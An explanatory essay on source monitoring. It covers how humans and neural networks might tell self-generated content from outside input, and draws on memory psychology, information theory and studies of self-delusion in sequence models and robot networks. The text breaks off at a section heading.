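# Source Monitoring in Neural Networks Trained Only on a Task

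## What source monitoring is, and what it would mean in a network

Source monitoring is the process of working out where a piece of remembered information came from. Someone who hears a rumour from a colleague, for example, might remember it a month later as a news report. Psychologists have studied such errors in people for more than forty years. An artificial neural network, the type of program behind chatbots and game-playing agents, can make the same kind of error because much of the material it processes is material it produced a moment earlier. Engineers can train a network to state which material is its own, or they can mark the difference in its input. It is a separate question whether a network learns to track the difference when it is trained only on some other task. The psychology is a sensible place to start, since people's memories don't come with their sources labelled either.

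### The source monitoring framework

Reality monitoring, a narrower idea than source monitoring, came first. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term for how people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined, as when someone wonders whether they took their medication or just thought about taking it. The problem grew out of research on comprehension. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and often remember hearing that he broke it. If people routinely add to a sentence as they understand it, something must limit how much they add. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalled wondering what keeps people from "careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication".

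In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay included this problem in a wider framework, source monitoring, which also covers telling one outside source from another, such as which of two friends made a remark. They kept the name "reality monitoring" for discriminating "memories of internally generated information from memories of externally derived information", in a passage of their paper that the online vocabulary Loterre reproduces.

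The framework's central claim is that memories do not normally carry a label identifying their source, so people infer it from what the memory is like. A memory of a perceived event tends to hold more perceptual detail and more about time and place, while a memory of an imagined event tends to hold more traces of mental effort, such as the effort of calling up an image. The two kinds of memory differ only on average and overlap (some dreams are more vivid than some waking events), so a person who relies on these differences will sometimes be wrong. Johnson and Mitchell stress that the same process produces both right and wrong attributions.

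Most of these judgements are quick, but some are slower and involve reasoning. For example, someone may vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. People are more likely to use this slower reasoning when a mistake would have bad consequences for them.

### An experiment with imagined voices

If people judge source by features, they should confuse imagined events with perceived ones more often when the two are more alike, even if they remember the events themselves just as well. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) tested this on 24 undergraduates in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*. Each student heard an assistant say some common words, such as "bird", and was told to imagine others. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the assistant's voice, and another in a third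 person's voice. After about three minutes of chat, the students took a surprise test in which they sorted 60 words, half of them new, into heard, imagined and new.

The recognition score below is the share of all words that students correctly sorted into old and new, whatever source they named. The origin score is the share of correctly recognised old words for which they also named the right source. Guessing would give about 50%.

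| Voice in which students imagined the words | Recognition | Origin score | Imagined words called "heard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 84% | 89% | 12% |
| A third person's | 77% | 78% | 17% |
| The speaker's | 80% | 62% | 44% |

Recognition did not differ reliably between the groups, but the origin score did. Students who imagined words in the speaker's voice scored lower than both other groups and attributed more than half of the imagined words they recognised to the speaker. Students in all groups rarely mistook a heard word for an imagined one (7% to 12%). Each group had only seven to nine students, but a second experiment, in which 15 women each did both versions, gave the same pattern, with 75% for words imagined in their own voice and 64% for words imagined in the speaker's.

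Johnson and colleagues took this as evidence against tags. If each memory carried a simple mark, "external" or "internal", and errors came from losing that mark, the imagined voice should make no difference, because the mark would be as easy to lose with one voice as with another. This argument counts against a tag that operates alone, but it does not exclude a mixed system in which a tag often goes missing and people then fall back on features. An experiment of this design could hardly distinguish such a system from one with no tags.

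A later, larger experiment supports the same point about features. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs", some complete and some missing the second word, which participants had to come up with. Participants were worse at identifying a word as their own when they had heard the pairs through headphones than when they had read them on a screen, presumably because inner speech is more like heard speech than like print. They also mistook self-generated words for presented ones more often than the reverse. Garrison and colleagues discuss another possible cue, the efference copy (an internal duplicate of a motor command), which could identify an action as one's own as it happens.

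This literature does not establish how a network must monitor sources. Training could in principle lead it to use a dedicated source tag, rely on features, or do neither.

### The machine-learning terms

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights, determine the network's output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, and each step moves them in a direction that should lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. For an agent that acts in an environment, training instead adjusts the weights to increase a reward.

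For example, a small agent might have to walk to a hidden object. The agent walks to a place *a*, and the object's true place is *y*. The loss *ℓ*(*a*, *y*) grows with the distance between them. This is a task loss, meaning that it has no term that scores judgements about source. In some episodes the environment displays the object's place early on, while in others the display stays blank and the agent has to estimate the place from scattered clues. The source variable *S* records where each remembered place came from, with *S* = 1 if the network worked it out itself and *S* = 0 if the display supplied it. The experimenter can look *S* up in the log of the episode, but *S* does not appear in *ℓ*.

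There are two obvious ways to give a network source information directly. Explicit source supervision tells the network the correct source or rewards it for reporting the source correctly, for example through an extra loss term that penalises wrong answers to "shown or estimated?". A supplied label reveals *S* in the input, such as a fixed slot that only ever carries outside information, or the role tags that separate the user's words from the model's in a chatbot's text. A network with either of these may handle sources very well, but its success does not show what the task loss produces by itself.

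The small agent's memory is held in its hidden state, the internal activity that the network carries from one time step to the next. In a language model, much of the memory is held in the context window, the text that the model can read while producing its next word. That text includes the model's own earlier words as well as the user's.

Researchers look inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a variable, here *S*, from the hidden state. Training the probe requires examples with known sources, but this is not explicit source supervision because the network's weights stay fixed while the probe learns. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see what depends on it. A seed sets the random starting point of a training run, so "five seeds" means five independent runs. Networks that differ only in seed can develop different internal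 solutions, which makes a single run weak evidence about what a kind of training tends to produce.

### What counts as a network's own content

In the human experiments, a word counts as imagined because an experimenter told someone to imagine it. It is less obvious what should count as imagined in a network.

The simplest case is an output that comes back as input. A language model produces a word, the word joins the context window, and at the next step the model processes it like everything else there. A robot's movement likewise shows up in its next camera image. A guess held in memory, by contrast, never leaves the network. The small agent's estimate of the object's location sits in its hidden state, possibly in much the same form as a location that the display supplied. An activity pattern can also have no outside cause. Random noise in the units might by chance produce a pattern close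 to one that a real input would have left. This cannot happen in a network with no noise and a fixed starting state, because every pattern then traces back to some input.

The same observation complicates the case of the guess. An estimate is based on earlier clues that came from outside, so "self-produced" cannot mean independent of outside input. A workable rule is to count an item as supplied if the input contained that very item, and as self-produced if the network's computation filled it in.

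Copied words are hard to assign to a single source. A language model that repeats a user's word has both received the word and produced it. Garrison and colleagues' study raised a similar problem. In some blocks, people spoke every word pair aloud, including pairs that had been presented complete, so having said a word did not show that they had thought of it. Source accuracy was still higher after speaking than after silent thought. They suggest this may be because planning to say a word one has just come up with is more complex than planning to repeat one. For a network, the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether *S* depends on who produced the item or who first supplied its content, because the two choices can give opposite answers for the same word.

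### Decodable, used, reported

"The network keeps track of the source" can mean several things, and papers do not always separate them.

In the weakest sense, source monitoring in a network can mean that the source is decodable. A probe can recover *S* from the hidden state, on episodes the probe has not seen before, more often than always guessing the more common source would. In the example, the display is lit in one kind of episode and blank in the other, and a lit display leaves traces in the activity whether or not the network monitors sources. Even a network with random, untrained weights might well pass this test.

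A stronger reading is that the network uses the information, meaning that its behaviour depends on it. Suppose the agent normally stops for a second look when it is relying on an estimate, but walks straight on when the display showed it the place. An experimenter could alter the part of the hidden state that carries *S* and leave the remembered place unchanged. If the agent now skips the second look, the network was using the source information. If nothing changes, either the network was not using it or the experimenter altered the wrong part.

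Source monitoring can also mean that the network reports the source, outputting *S* when asked. An agent whose only outputs are movements cannot do this, no matter how much its behaviour depends on *S*.

Research on people offers a possible example of information that can be decoded but goes unused. In *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality-monitoring Task*, Kensinger and Schacter (2006) showed participants the names of objects and encouraged them to picture each one. A photo followed half of the names. One or two days later, 16 of these people were scanned while they judged for each name whether they had seen its photo. They answered "yes" for 62% of the photographed objects, 33% of those they had only imagined and 16% of new ones. Part of the precuneus, a region that earlier studies link to visual processing, was more active when a "yes" was right than when it was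 wrong, so brain activity differed between true and false memories that received the same answer. Kensinger and Schacter suggest that any amount of sensory detail above some threshold leads to a "yes", and that differences above the threshold do not affect the decision. This is an interpretation of activity averaged over many trials. They did not change the activity to see whether the answers would also change, which an experimenter can do with a network.

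A model can also report a source correctly without inferring it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the human task to language models, and every model identified the words it had generated itself with 100% accuracy. The paper attributes this to the generated word still being in the context window when the model made its judgement. Because the models could look up the answer, their perfect score does not show that they inferred the source from features like those that people rely on.

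The human case does not settle whether training on a task alone would produce source tracking. People's memories don't come with source labels, but people do get some explicit source supervision, since parents and friends tell them that they dreamed something or that they heard it from a cousin and not on the radio. A network trained only on a task gets no such corrections. The question is whether training still leads the network to hold information about where its content came from, and to act on it, when the loss has no term for *S* and the input has no source label.

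## When a task loss rewards keeping track of the source

A task loss with no term for the source *S* can still favour networks that keep track of *S* if knowing it improves their answers, which is true only on some tasks. For a simple task, an experimenter can calculate the benefit before training.

### The value of source information

Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X* the content of the items that the network holds (for example, two remembered places for the hidden object), and *C* any other information it has when it answers. The value of source information is

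*I*(*Y*; *S* | *X*, *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*, *S*)

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the content and the context. The second term is the average uncertainty left for someone who also knows the source. The difference, called conditional mutual information, is the information the source adds about the answer, and it is never negative.

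This quantity is exactly how far source information can lower the best achievable average log loss, because the lowest average that any predictor can reach equals the remaining entropy. Networks that output probabilities, such as language models, usually train on log loss, which is log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of extra information more generally, as the best expected loss without it minus the best expected loss with it. The paper requires that merely re-describing the thing to be predicted should not make the extra information more useful. If the answer has three or more possible values, conditional mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor. For yes/no questions,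 other measures also meet it, including the gain in accuracy.

If the value is zero, the best predictor without the source does as well as the best predictor with it, so the loss doesn't favour a network that has a mechanism for tracking sources over one that lacks it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe the same situation for decisions. They call an observation material if removing it lowers the highest expected utility that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can reach. In one of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The example assumes that grades depend on schooling but not on gender, so only seeing the school helps the predictor. An optimal policy can ignore an immaterial observation but doesn't have to, so a network might track sources as a harmless by-product even when the value is zero.

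### A worked example

Suppose a network has to answer a yes/no question, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. It has two claims about the answer. One is an observation that is right 90% of the time, and the other is the network's own guess, which is right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, and nothing in the claims themselves shows which one is the observation.

The claims disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of trials.

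| | Share of trials | Best accuracy without the source | Best accuracy with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agree | 58% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Claims disagree | 42% | 50% | 85.7% |
| All trials | 100% | 75% | 90% |

Knowing the source helps only when the claims disagree. In those cases, a network without the source can do no better than pick a claim at random, while a network with the source can follow the observation, which is right in 36 of every 42 disagreements. This accounts for the whole gain of 15 percentage points. The source provides about 0.41 bits of information per disagreement, or 0.17 bits averaged over all trials.

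Without the source, the best accuracy in this set-up is the average of the two reliabilities, so knowing the source improves accuracy by half the difference between them. If both claims are right 90% of the time, they still disagree on 18% of trials, but the best accuracy is 90% with or without the source. If the observation is right 90% of the time and the network's guess 88%, knowing the source adds one percentage point. The gain would be the same if the guess were the more reliable claim. The loss rewards telling the more reliable claim from the less reliable one, and the source matters only because reliability varies with it.

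Knowing the source can reduce log loss without improving accuracy. Suppose the network holds a single claim, which is an observation in half the episodes and a guess in the other half, with the same reliabilities as before. The best answer is to repeat the claim in both cases, so accuracy is 75% with or without the source. Knowing the source still lowers log loss from 0.81 to 0.72 bits, because the network can be more confident after observations than after guesses. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that a variable can be statistically related to utility without raising the utility of an optimal policy.

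Whether tracking the source reduces the loss also depends on what the network can do. Suppose the agent holds the same single claim as before, but can now take a second look that always reveals the truth. A wrong answer adds 1 point to its loss, and a second look adds 0.2. Without the source, its best policy is to look every time, for a loss of 0.2 per episode. With the source, it can look only when it is relying on a guess, which lowers its average loss to 0.15.

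### What else has to hold

Both sources have to occur in training. If the display works in every training episode and the agent never has to rely on an estimate, *S* never varies and tracking it gains nothing during training, even if it would be useful afterward. The average gain also depends on how often the network holds two competing claims. If this happens in only 1% of episodes, the gain of 15 points averages 0.15 points across all episodes.

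A task loss rewards keeping track of the source only if no supplied label already identifies it. If observations have a fixed memory slot, *C* reveals the source and *S* adds no information beyond *C*, so the network can reach 90% by reading the slot.

This condition shows that *S* depends on what the experimenter counts as *X* and *C*. In a network with no noise and a fixed starting state, the full history of inputs determines which items came from outside, so if *C* included that whole history, *S* would be zero on every task. *S* is informative only if *C* is limited to what the network would keep anyway. It then measures how much worse the network does at the task when it loses track of the source. Similarly, if guesses are vaguer than observations, as imagined events tend to be vaguer than perceived ones in people, the loss may reward a network for judging the source by vagueness, even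 though counting vagueness as part of *X* lowers *S*.

There may also be an easier way to do the task. In the worked example, the observation is always more reliable than the network's guess, so a network could drop its guess as soon as an observation arrives and reach 90% without remembering any source. To make it remember the source for longer, the task would need to include later information that changes which claim to trust, such as a signal that today's display was faulty.

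Finally, the network has to be able to learn the distinction, so the two kinds of item must differ in some way when the network stores them. Sometimes the environment has to provide that difference. For example, the agents in Wu and Xiao (2026), *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, learned to detect errors in their own messages from task pressure alone, but the environment had to supply an echo channel that returned an agent's own message to it. The benefit of learning the distinction also has to outweigh the drawbacks, which include taking up memory that the network could use for something else and any penalty that training places on large weights.

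The formula describes the best possible predictor, and a predictor fitted to limited data can fall well short of it. In *From Association to Decision Value*, Serikbayev, Basit and Shafique (2026) tried to predict which sets of robot demonstrations would produce the best navigation policies. They tested adding a variable that measured how often the demonstrator changed its first move when only the goal changed. The variable correlated with the outcome, but on 80 new sets of demonstrations the improvement in log score was too small to distinguish from zero, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual quality fell from 0.59 to 0.49. An ideal predictor can't do worse with an extra variable, since it can always ignore it. These were small statistical models rather than neural networks, but a network that learns from finite data faces the same difficulty and may fail to exploit a small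 positive value of *S*.

### Why ordinary pretraining gives little reason

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next word in a huge collection of text. Its input at every step is the actual text, whatever the model predicted. If other people wrote all of that text, every input word comes from outside, so *S* is constant and carries no information. After pretraining, the model reads its own output as input and *S* starts to vary, but the weights no longer change.

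*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong when a model doesn't distinguish its own actions from an expert's. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every opened box in the records contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box without being given the prize's location. It picks box 1 at random, treats that choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

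A good predictor should update its beliefs about where the prize is when the expert chooses a box, because the expert knows the location. The model chooses without that knowledge, so the predictor should wait to update until it sees what is inside the box. Ortega and colleagues call the failure to make this distinction self-delusion. If the training data had contained equal numbers of the expert's and the model's choices, unmarked, knowing the source would have improved prediction of the contents by 0.31 bits, but it gives no improvement when all the records come from the expert.

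The error can build up over many steps. In another example from the paper, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time. The paper prints three runs of 20 choices in which the model treated its own past choices as the expert's, and in two of them it settled on a wrong machine. In three further runs, the model updated only on the payouts, and each time it explored for a while and then mostly played the best machine. These six runs only illustrate the effect, but the mathematics behind them is general.

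Self-delusion occurs only if the expert knew something the model cannot see. If the context already reveals where the prize is, treating the model's own choice as the expert's does no harm. In the formula, *C* then determines the answer and *S* adds no information.

### What training on the model's own outputs changes

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same problem could arise in a language model. A model with too little information to identify a research paper's author outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Its input then includes a statement that Maxwell is the author. In human-written text, people who name an author usually have some basis for it, so the model continues as if Maxwell's authorship were established. A larger model trained on more of the same text would have the same problem, because its predictions about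 that text are already correct.

They argue that the remedy is to train the model further on its own outputs, and they prove that, in a simplified setting, doing this repeatedly eliminates self-delusion in the limit. Their experiments on simple games with Decision Transformers, which are sequence models that choose actions, agree with the proof. They also point out that developers already train models on their own outputs when turning a pretrained model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, the model writes replies and training adjusts it according to how well people are likely to rate them.

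Such training can reward source tracking, but it does not guarantee that a network will learn it. If every action in the new data is the model's own, *S* is constant again, this time with the other value, and the model could learn that actions in this setting carry no evidence about hidden facts. *S* is useful only if training mixes the model's outputs with outside material, the two differ in what they imply, and nothing else in the input reveals the difference.

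Learning to track the source in full could take a lot of training. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word the model produced and the same word from outside as two different symbols. With three yes/no symbols, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64, and the model would need the right kind of training signal for each.

### Dialogue and AI-written text

Dialogue is less clear-cut. Pretraining text includes many conversations, and predicting them well requires keeping track of who said what. Because the model produced none of the lines, this is source monitoring between outside speakers. Learning to do this might give a model skills that it could later apply to its own words, but pretraining does not reward doing so.

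Chatbot training puts the user's words and the model's in the same context, but the role tags usually remove much of the reward for working out the source in any other way. Some reward may remain where the tags are not enough, such as when a user pastes in one of the model's earlier answers. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined fast-food chatbot that keeps claiming cheeseburgers are on the menu after the user has corrected it. They attribute this to the model treating its own earlier sentences as ordinary evidence. They conclude that a model would have to learn each word both as its own and as the user's, since either party might produce any given word.

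Ortega and colleagues noted in 2021 that the web already contained machine-written text, and warned that training a model on text it had generated would only confirm its delusions. Such text does not make *S* vary in the sense used here, because the model in training did not produce it during the current prediction. Machine-written text may well differ from human text in style and reliability, though, so recognising it could lower the loss. A model might therefore learn to recognise text like its own, which matters for experiments that ask base and chat models to identify their own writing. This ability is different from keeping track of what it has just written.

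The pretraining argument also covers only outputs that come back as input, not guesses that stay inside the network. A model reading a detective story might infer early on that the butler is abroad and later read that he was in the house. The inference and the statement differ in reliability, so pretraining could in principle reward distinguishing them. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that pretraining teaches a model to recognise its own words, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it teaches a model to separate what it inferred from what it read.

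### Information that does not affect the loss

A probe may find traces of the source even when knowing the source doesn't help with the task, because networks can hold information that doesn't affect their performance.

*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) demonstrates this with simple recurrent networks, which have a hidden state like the small agent's. "Low-rank" means that a few vectors determine all the connections between units. These networks have four vectors, including one for the input and one for the output. Ten numbers describe the vectors, four for their squared lengths and six for the overlaps between pairs. In the nonlinear version of the network, seven of these numbers determine what the network does, and therefore its loss. The other three affect only how it learns from then on. Ger and Barak call the two groups loss-visible and loss-invisible.

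Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of twin networks, identical at the start. One twin in each pair first learned to remember the sign of the latest input pulse, and the other learned to add up noisy evidence. Both then learned the same third task, imitating the output of a fixed network, and ended up behaving almost identically. Ger and Barak used a simple classifier to identify from the ten numbers which task each network had learned first. After they added a little noise to the numbers, the classifier could still identify the first task from the loss-invisible ones, but its accuracy on the loss-visible ones was at chance. Without the noise, it could also use the loss-visible numbers, because training had not quite converged and tiny differences remained.

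Such traces do not always survive. Ger and Barak trained linear networks with plain gradient descent on one task, then a second, then the first again. Even the numbers that do not affect the loss returned exactly to their earlier values. Adding noise to the training targets prevented this, as did using Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent.

The evidence for source monitoring is indirect. These networks kept a trace of their training in their connections, whereas *S* concerns individual items and would usually be in the hidden state. The simulations of twins also tracked the ten numbers directly, under a simplifying assumption about the weights, and each test of the classifier used only four networks. Still, these results show that information can remain in a network when the current task gives no reason to keep it. Recovering *S* with a probe therefore doesn't establish that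 the task loss rewarded source tracking. It would help to train a second set of networks on the version of the worked example in which both claims are right 90% of the time. If a probe recovers *S* equally well from those, the reward for knowing the source is probably not why it can be recovered from the first set.

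## Ways a network could tell its own content from outside content

A task loss may reward a network for identifying where an item came from, but it doesn't determine how the network does this. There are at least four possible ways, and a network might combine them.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What the network computes | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a supplied label | An item and a mark that gives its source away | Only what the mark means | The source that the mark indicates | The mark is missing or wrong |
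| Comparator | Incoming material and a prediction or intention that the network has kept | The gap between the two | "Self" if the gap is small | An outside event happens to match the prediction, or the network's own action has an unexpected result |
| Inference from cues | Features of the item, such as its style, detail or strength | Which source these features are more typical of | A best guess about the source | The item has features typical of the other source |
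| Source tag | An item and a judgement of its source, made when the network stores it | A link between the item and the judgement | The stored judgement, whenever the network recalls the item | The judgement was wrong, or the link is lost or leads to another item |

### Reading a supplied label

A network can identify an item's source from a reliable label, such as a fixed memory slot or a chatbot's role tags, without examining the item. This can fail with prefill, which is text that someone else places in a language model's reply as if the model had written it. The role tags mark prefill as the model's, so a model that relied only on them would always accept it as its own.

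Experimenters can also supply a label by accident. Any feature that correlates with the source throughout training works as a label, such as when an item arrives or how bright it is. The network may then learn only this feature, rather than a more general way to tell the sources apart.

### Comparing input with a prediction

A comparator relies on the network's own record of what it did or meant to do. Animals appear to have something similar. When an animal moves, its brain sends its sensory systems a copy of the motor command, or a prediction of what the movement will feel like. This signal is called an efference copy or corollary discharge. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it lets the brain weaken or cancel input that the animal caused itself, so that outside events stand out.

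Psychologists call the weakening of sensations caused by one's own movements sensory attenuation, and it is a common explanation of why people can't tickle themselves. *Emergence of sensory attenuation based upon the free-energy principle* (Idei, Ohata and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the attenuation diminished when the sensation came late or followed a different path from the movement.

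The simplest version of the rule is

judge "self" if ‖*x* − *x̂*(*c*)‖ < *θ*, and "outside" otherwise.

Here *c* is the network's command, *x̂*(*c*) is the input it predicts from that command, *x* is the input that arrives, and *θ* is a threshold. A forward model is the component that turns commands into predictions. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, point out that forward models are easy to train because sensory feedback provides the correct answer. A network can therefore learn the predictive part of a comparator without any information about sources, but training must still reward it for using the difference between prediction and input.

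Any threshold *θ* will produce some errors. If *θ* is low, slight sensor noise makes the network classify its own actions as external, and if *θ* is high, it classifies more outside events as its own. The prediction also has to depend on the command. A network could predict a clock's ticks almost perfectly without causing them, so a small gap suggests "self" only if the network would have predicted worse without knowing its command.

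A comparator also needs an input to compare. Wu and Xiao's agents, for example, learned a comparison of this kind from echoed messages. A guess that stays in the hidden state produces no new input, so the network would have to record that it made the guess in order to identify it later.

### A robot that reacted less to its own movements

Idei and colleagues tested whether sensory attenuation can develop through learning. They trained a recurrent network to predict what a simulated robot arm would sense, namely its three joint angles and the position of a red object. In the 24 training sequences for the self-produced context, the object was always where the hand was. They created 24 more sequences for the externally produced context by shuffling the pairings of arm and object movements, so the two contexts differed only in whether those movements matched.

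The training objective was to minimise a quantity called free energy:

*F* = ½(*x* − *x̂*)² + Σ *W*ₗ *D*(*q*ₗ ‖ *p*ₗ)

The first term is the error in predicting the robot's sensory input, and the second is a penalty for changing beliefs. Neither evaluates a judgement about source. The penalty is summed over the network's three levels: the sensory areas, an association area that connects them, and an executive area at the top. At each level *l*, the network has a belief *p*ₗ before it takes the new input into account and a belief *q*ₗ afterwards. *D* measures how far *q*ₗ has moved from *p*ₗ, and *W*ₗ, set to 0.005 at every level, is the weight given to that change.

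Idei and colleagues trained ten networks from different random weights and ran eight test trials with each. The robot now moved its own arm, and the object followed the hand for 100 time steps, then took an unrelated path that the network had not seen in training. Beliefs in the sensory areas changed less while the object followed the hand (*p* = 0.008) and were more confident beforehand (*p* = 0.009). In the trial that the paper illustrates, the state of the executive area jumped when the object stopped following the hand.

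They attribute the result to the number of causes. When one cause moves both hand and object, the association area can represent that cause once, and the sensory areas add little. When hand and object move separately, the sensory areas must represent details that the association area can't capture. In their view, the top-down signal is a prediction that regulates how errors flow through the network, which they distinguish from a copy of the motor command. The network therefore has no explicit threshold like the one in the rule above, but a mismatch between prediction and input still indicates which context the network is in.

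This is fairly good evidence that a network can learn something like a self/outside distinction from prediction alone. It also fits the earlier analysis of when source information is useful, since information about whether the object follows the hand makes the object easier to predict. But "self-produced" means rather little during training, because an experimenter recorded the arm movements by moving a physical robot's arm by hand, and the network controlled nothing until the test. The network learned whether the object moved with the hand, so it would presumably also have treated the object's movement as self-produced if someone else had moved the object in step with the hand.

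The design also made the problem easier. Each training sequence belonged entirely to one context, and the architecture gave each sequence a constant executive state, a natural place to store that context. The network never had to keep the sources of several items in memory at once. Every test trial began with the internal state set to values typical of the self-produced context, so the network only had to detect a change. In preliminary runs, Idei and colleagues found more attenuation with 15 units per area than with 10 or 20, and they used 15, so the effect may be smaller in general.

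Attenuation was not necessary for good predictions. When Idei and colleagues reduced the penalty on changing beliefs in the sensory areas, attenuation did not develop properly, but the network predicted its training data more accurately.

### A network that learned to find its hands

*Generation mechanism of cell assembly to store information about hand recognition* (Homma, 2019) analysed a network modelled on infants who repeatedly look at their own hands. Its 48 hidden units received visual input and proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Half of them also received a corollary discharge, computed from the network's last output by a simplified forward model that Homma built in. The training error was the distance between each hand and the centre of the field of view. The network got no reward for telling its hands from other objects.

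Homma argues that the network nevertheless learned to do so by comparing predicted with actual feedback. In tests, it brought a hand to the centre more often when it had both the sight of its hands and the corollary discharge than when Homma set either or both to zero. This is weak evidence for a comparator, because a network trained with an input often does worse without it, however it uses that input. The network also received proprioceptive input about where its hands were, so it could in principle have moved them into view without recognising anything it saw.

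The hands also had an accidental label, because their visual value during training was 0.5 and the other object's was 0.2. When Homma filled the field of view with 20 objects that had the same value as the hands, the success rate fell. Homma attributes this to the greater difficulty of finding the one object that matches all three kinds of input, but the network may instead have partly relied on the difference in value.

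Homma also disabled the most active hidden units, those with an output of at least 0.9. Late in training, this reduced the success rate by an average of 82%, and the reduction hardly depended on how many other objects were present or what they looked like. Homma concludes that these units store the information that distinguishes hands from other objects. But the units may just drive movement, in which case disabling them would have a similar effect.

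A more direct test would be a yoked control. The experimenter could give the network a corollary discharge recorded in another episode and leave everything else unchanged, so that the signal keeps its usual statistics but loses its link to the current episode. If the network compares this signal with its visual input, it should start to treat its own hand as a foreign object, or treat an object that happens to match the recording as its own hand.

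### Judging by strength and other cues

A network that has kept no prediction can still judge where an item came from by its features, as people do with memories. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) applies this idea to experiences as they happen. It notes that imagining something activates many of the same brain areas as seeing it, but usually more weakly and with less detail. Signals from the eye drive the early visual areas strongly, while imagery reaches them through feedback connections, which mostly adjust existing activity. The strength and precision of a signal are therefore evidence about its source.

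If people rely on this evidence, they should sometimes mistake strong imagery for perception and weak perception for imagery. Suppose strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for imagined items and 2 for perceived ones. A system that classifies everything above 1 as perceived gets 16% of each kind wrong. If more vivid imagery raises the imagined average to 1, the system mistakes half of all imagined items for perceived ones, while its errors about perceived items stay at 16%. The students who imagined words in the speaker's voice made similarly lopsided errors, although their cue was the voice.

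Dijkstra and colleagues cite some support for both predictions. In Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, people with more vivid imagery are more likely to have visual hallucinations. Conversely, people who are imagining an object sometimes fail to notice a picture of it, but only when the picture is barely visible. Mary Cheves West Perky described this effect in 1910. The link between imagery and hallucinations is a correlation, however, and Dijkstra and colleagues mention that the Perky effect might instead occur because believing one is imagining weakens the response to the picture.

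Strength can't be the only cue. Some people have extremely vivid imagery and still know they are imagining it, and people often correctly recognise a very faint sight as real. Control is another cue, since people can usually change what they imagine at will, but it can't be the only one either. People can also change what they see by directing their gaze, and people with post-traumatic stress disorder recognise intrusive images as their own even though they did not call them up. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that no single cue separates the two sources.

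Prediction error can suggest either source. Under the comparator rule, a small error suggests that the content is self-generated. Dijkstra and colleagues also consider the opposite hypothesis, that a large error suggests imagination, since real objects obey physics and do not suddenly appear or vanish. For example, most people would doubt their eyes if a polar bear suddenly appeared in the living room. The two hypotheses are compatible if they involve different predictions. The comparator's prediction comes from one's own command, whereas the polar bear violates a prediction about how the world works. An experimenter who finds that a network's source judgements depend on prediction error therefore has to establish which prediction is involved.

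Artificial networks could use cues of the same kind. A language model might recognise its text by style, and would then mistake anything someone else wrote in that style for its own. An experimenter can also adjust the strength of a concept directly by scaling its activity pattern and adding it to the model's internal state.

### Why a system that reuses its codes might need a discriminator

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has argued that a brain like ours needs a mechanism that evaluates such cues. Michel sets out the argument in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. Neurons that represent a face also fire when no face is present, because of random noise, because the person is holding a face in working memory, or because the person expects to see one. The content may be much the same in all these cases, but the person should believe that a face is present only when there is one, so something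 has to separate these similar signals. Lau calls this mechanism the discriminator. He also uses it to explain consciousness, but the argument for a discriminator does not depend on that claim.

The argument applies to any network that stores its guesses in the same form as its observations but should treat the two differently. It shows that such a network would benefit from a way to tell them apart, though not that training would produce one. A network could also avoid the problem by storing guesses and observations in different forms. Or it might not need a separate mechanism, because if weak signals had less influence on later processing, guesses would count for less without anything judging their source.

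Michel suggests that the discriminator's main cue is how far a signal stands out from background noise, and that assumptions about the noise can cause it to make errors. When researchers disturbed people's visual cortex with added noise in one experiment, the people became less accurate at a visual task but more confident. Michel attributes this to the discriminator, which he suggests did not adjust to the higher noise and classified more of it as real.

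The opposite error may occur when researchers use a special contact lens to project an image that moves with the eye, which real objects do not normally do. The image usually fades from view although the light is still there. On Michel's account, the discriminator rejects the image. These findings fit the theory, but they concern how visible things are and how confident people feel. None of the participants had to say whether they had produced anything themselves.

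### Storing a tag with each item

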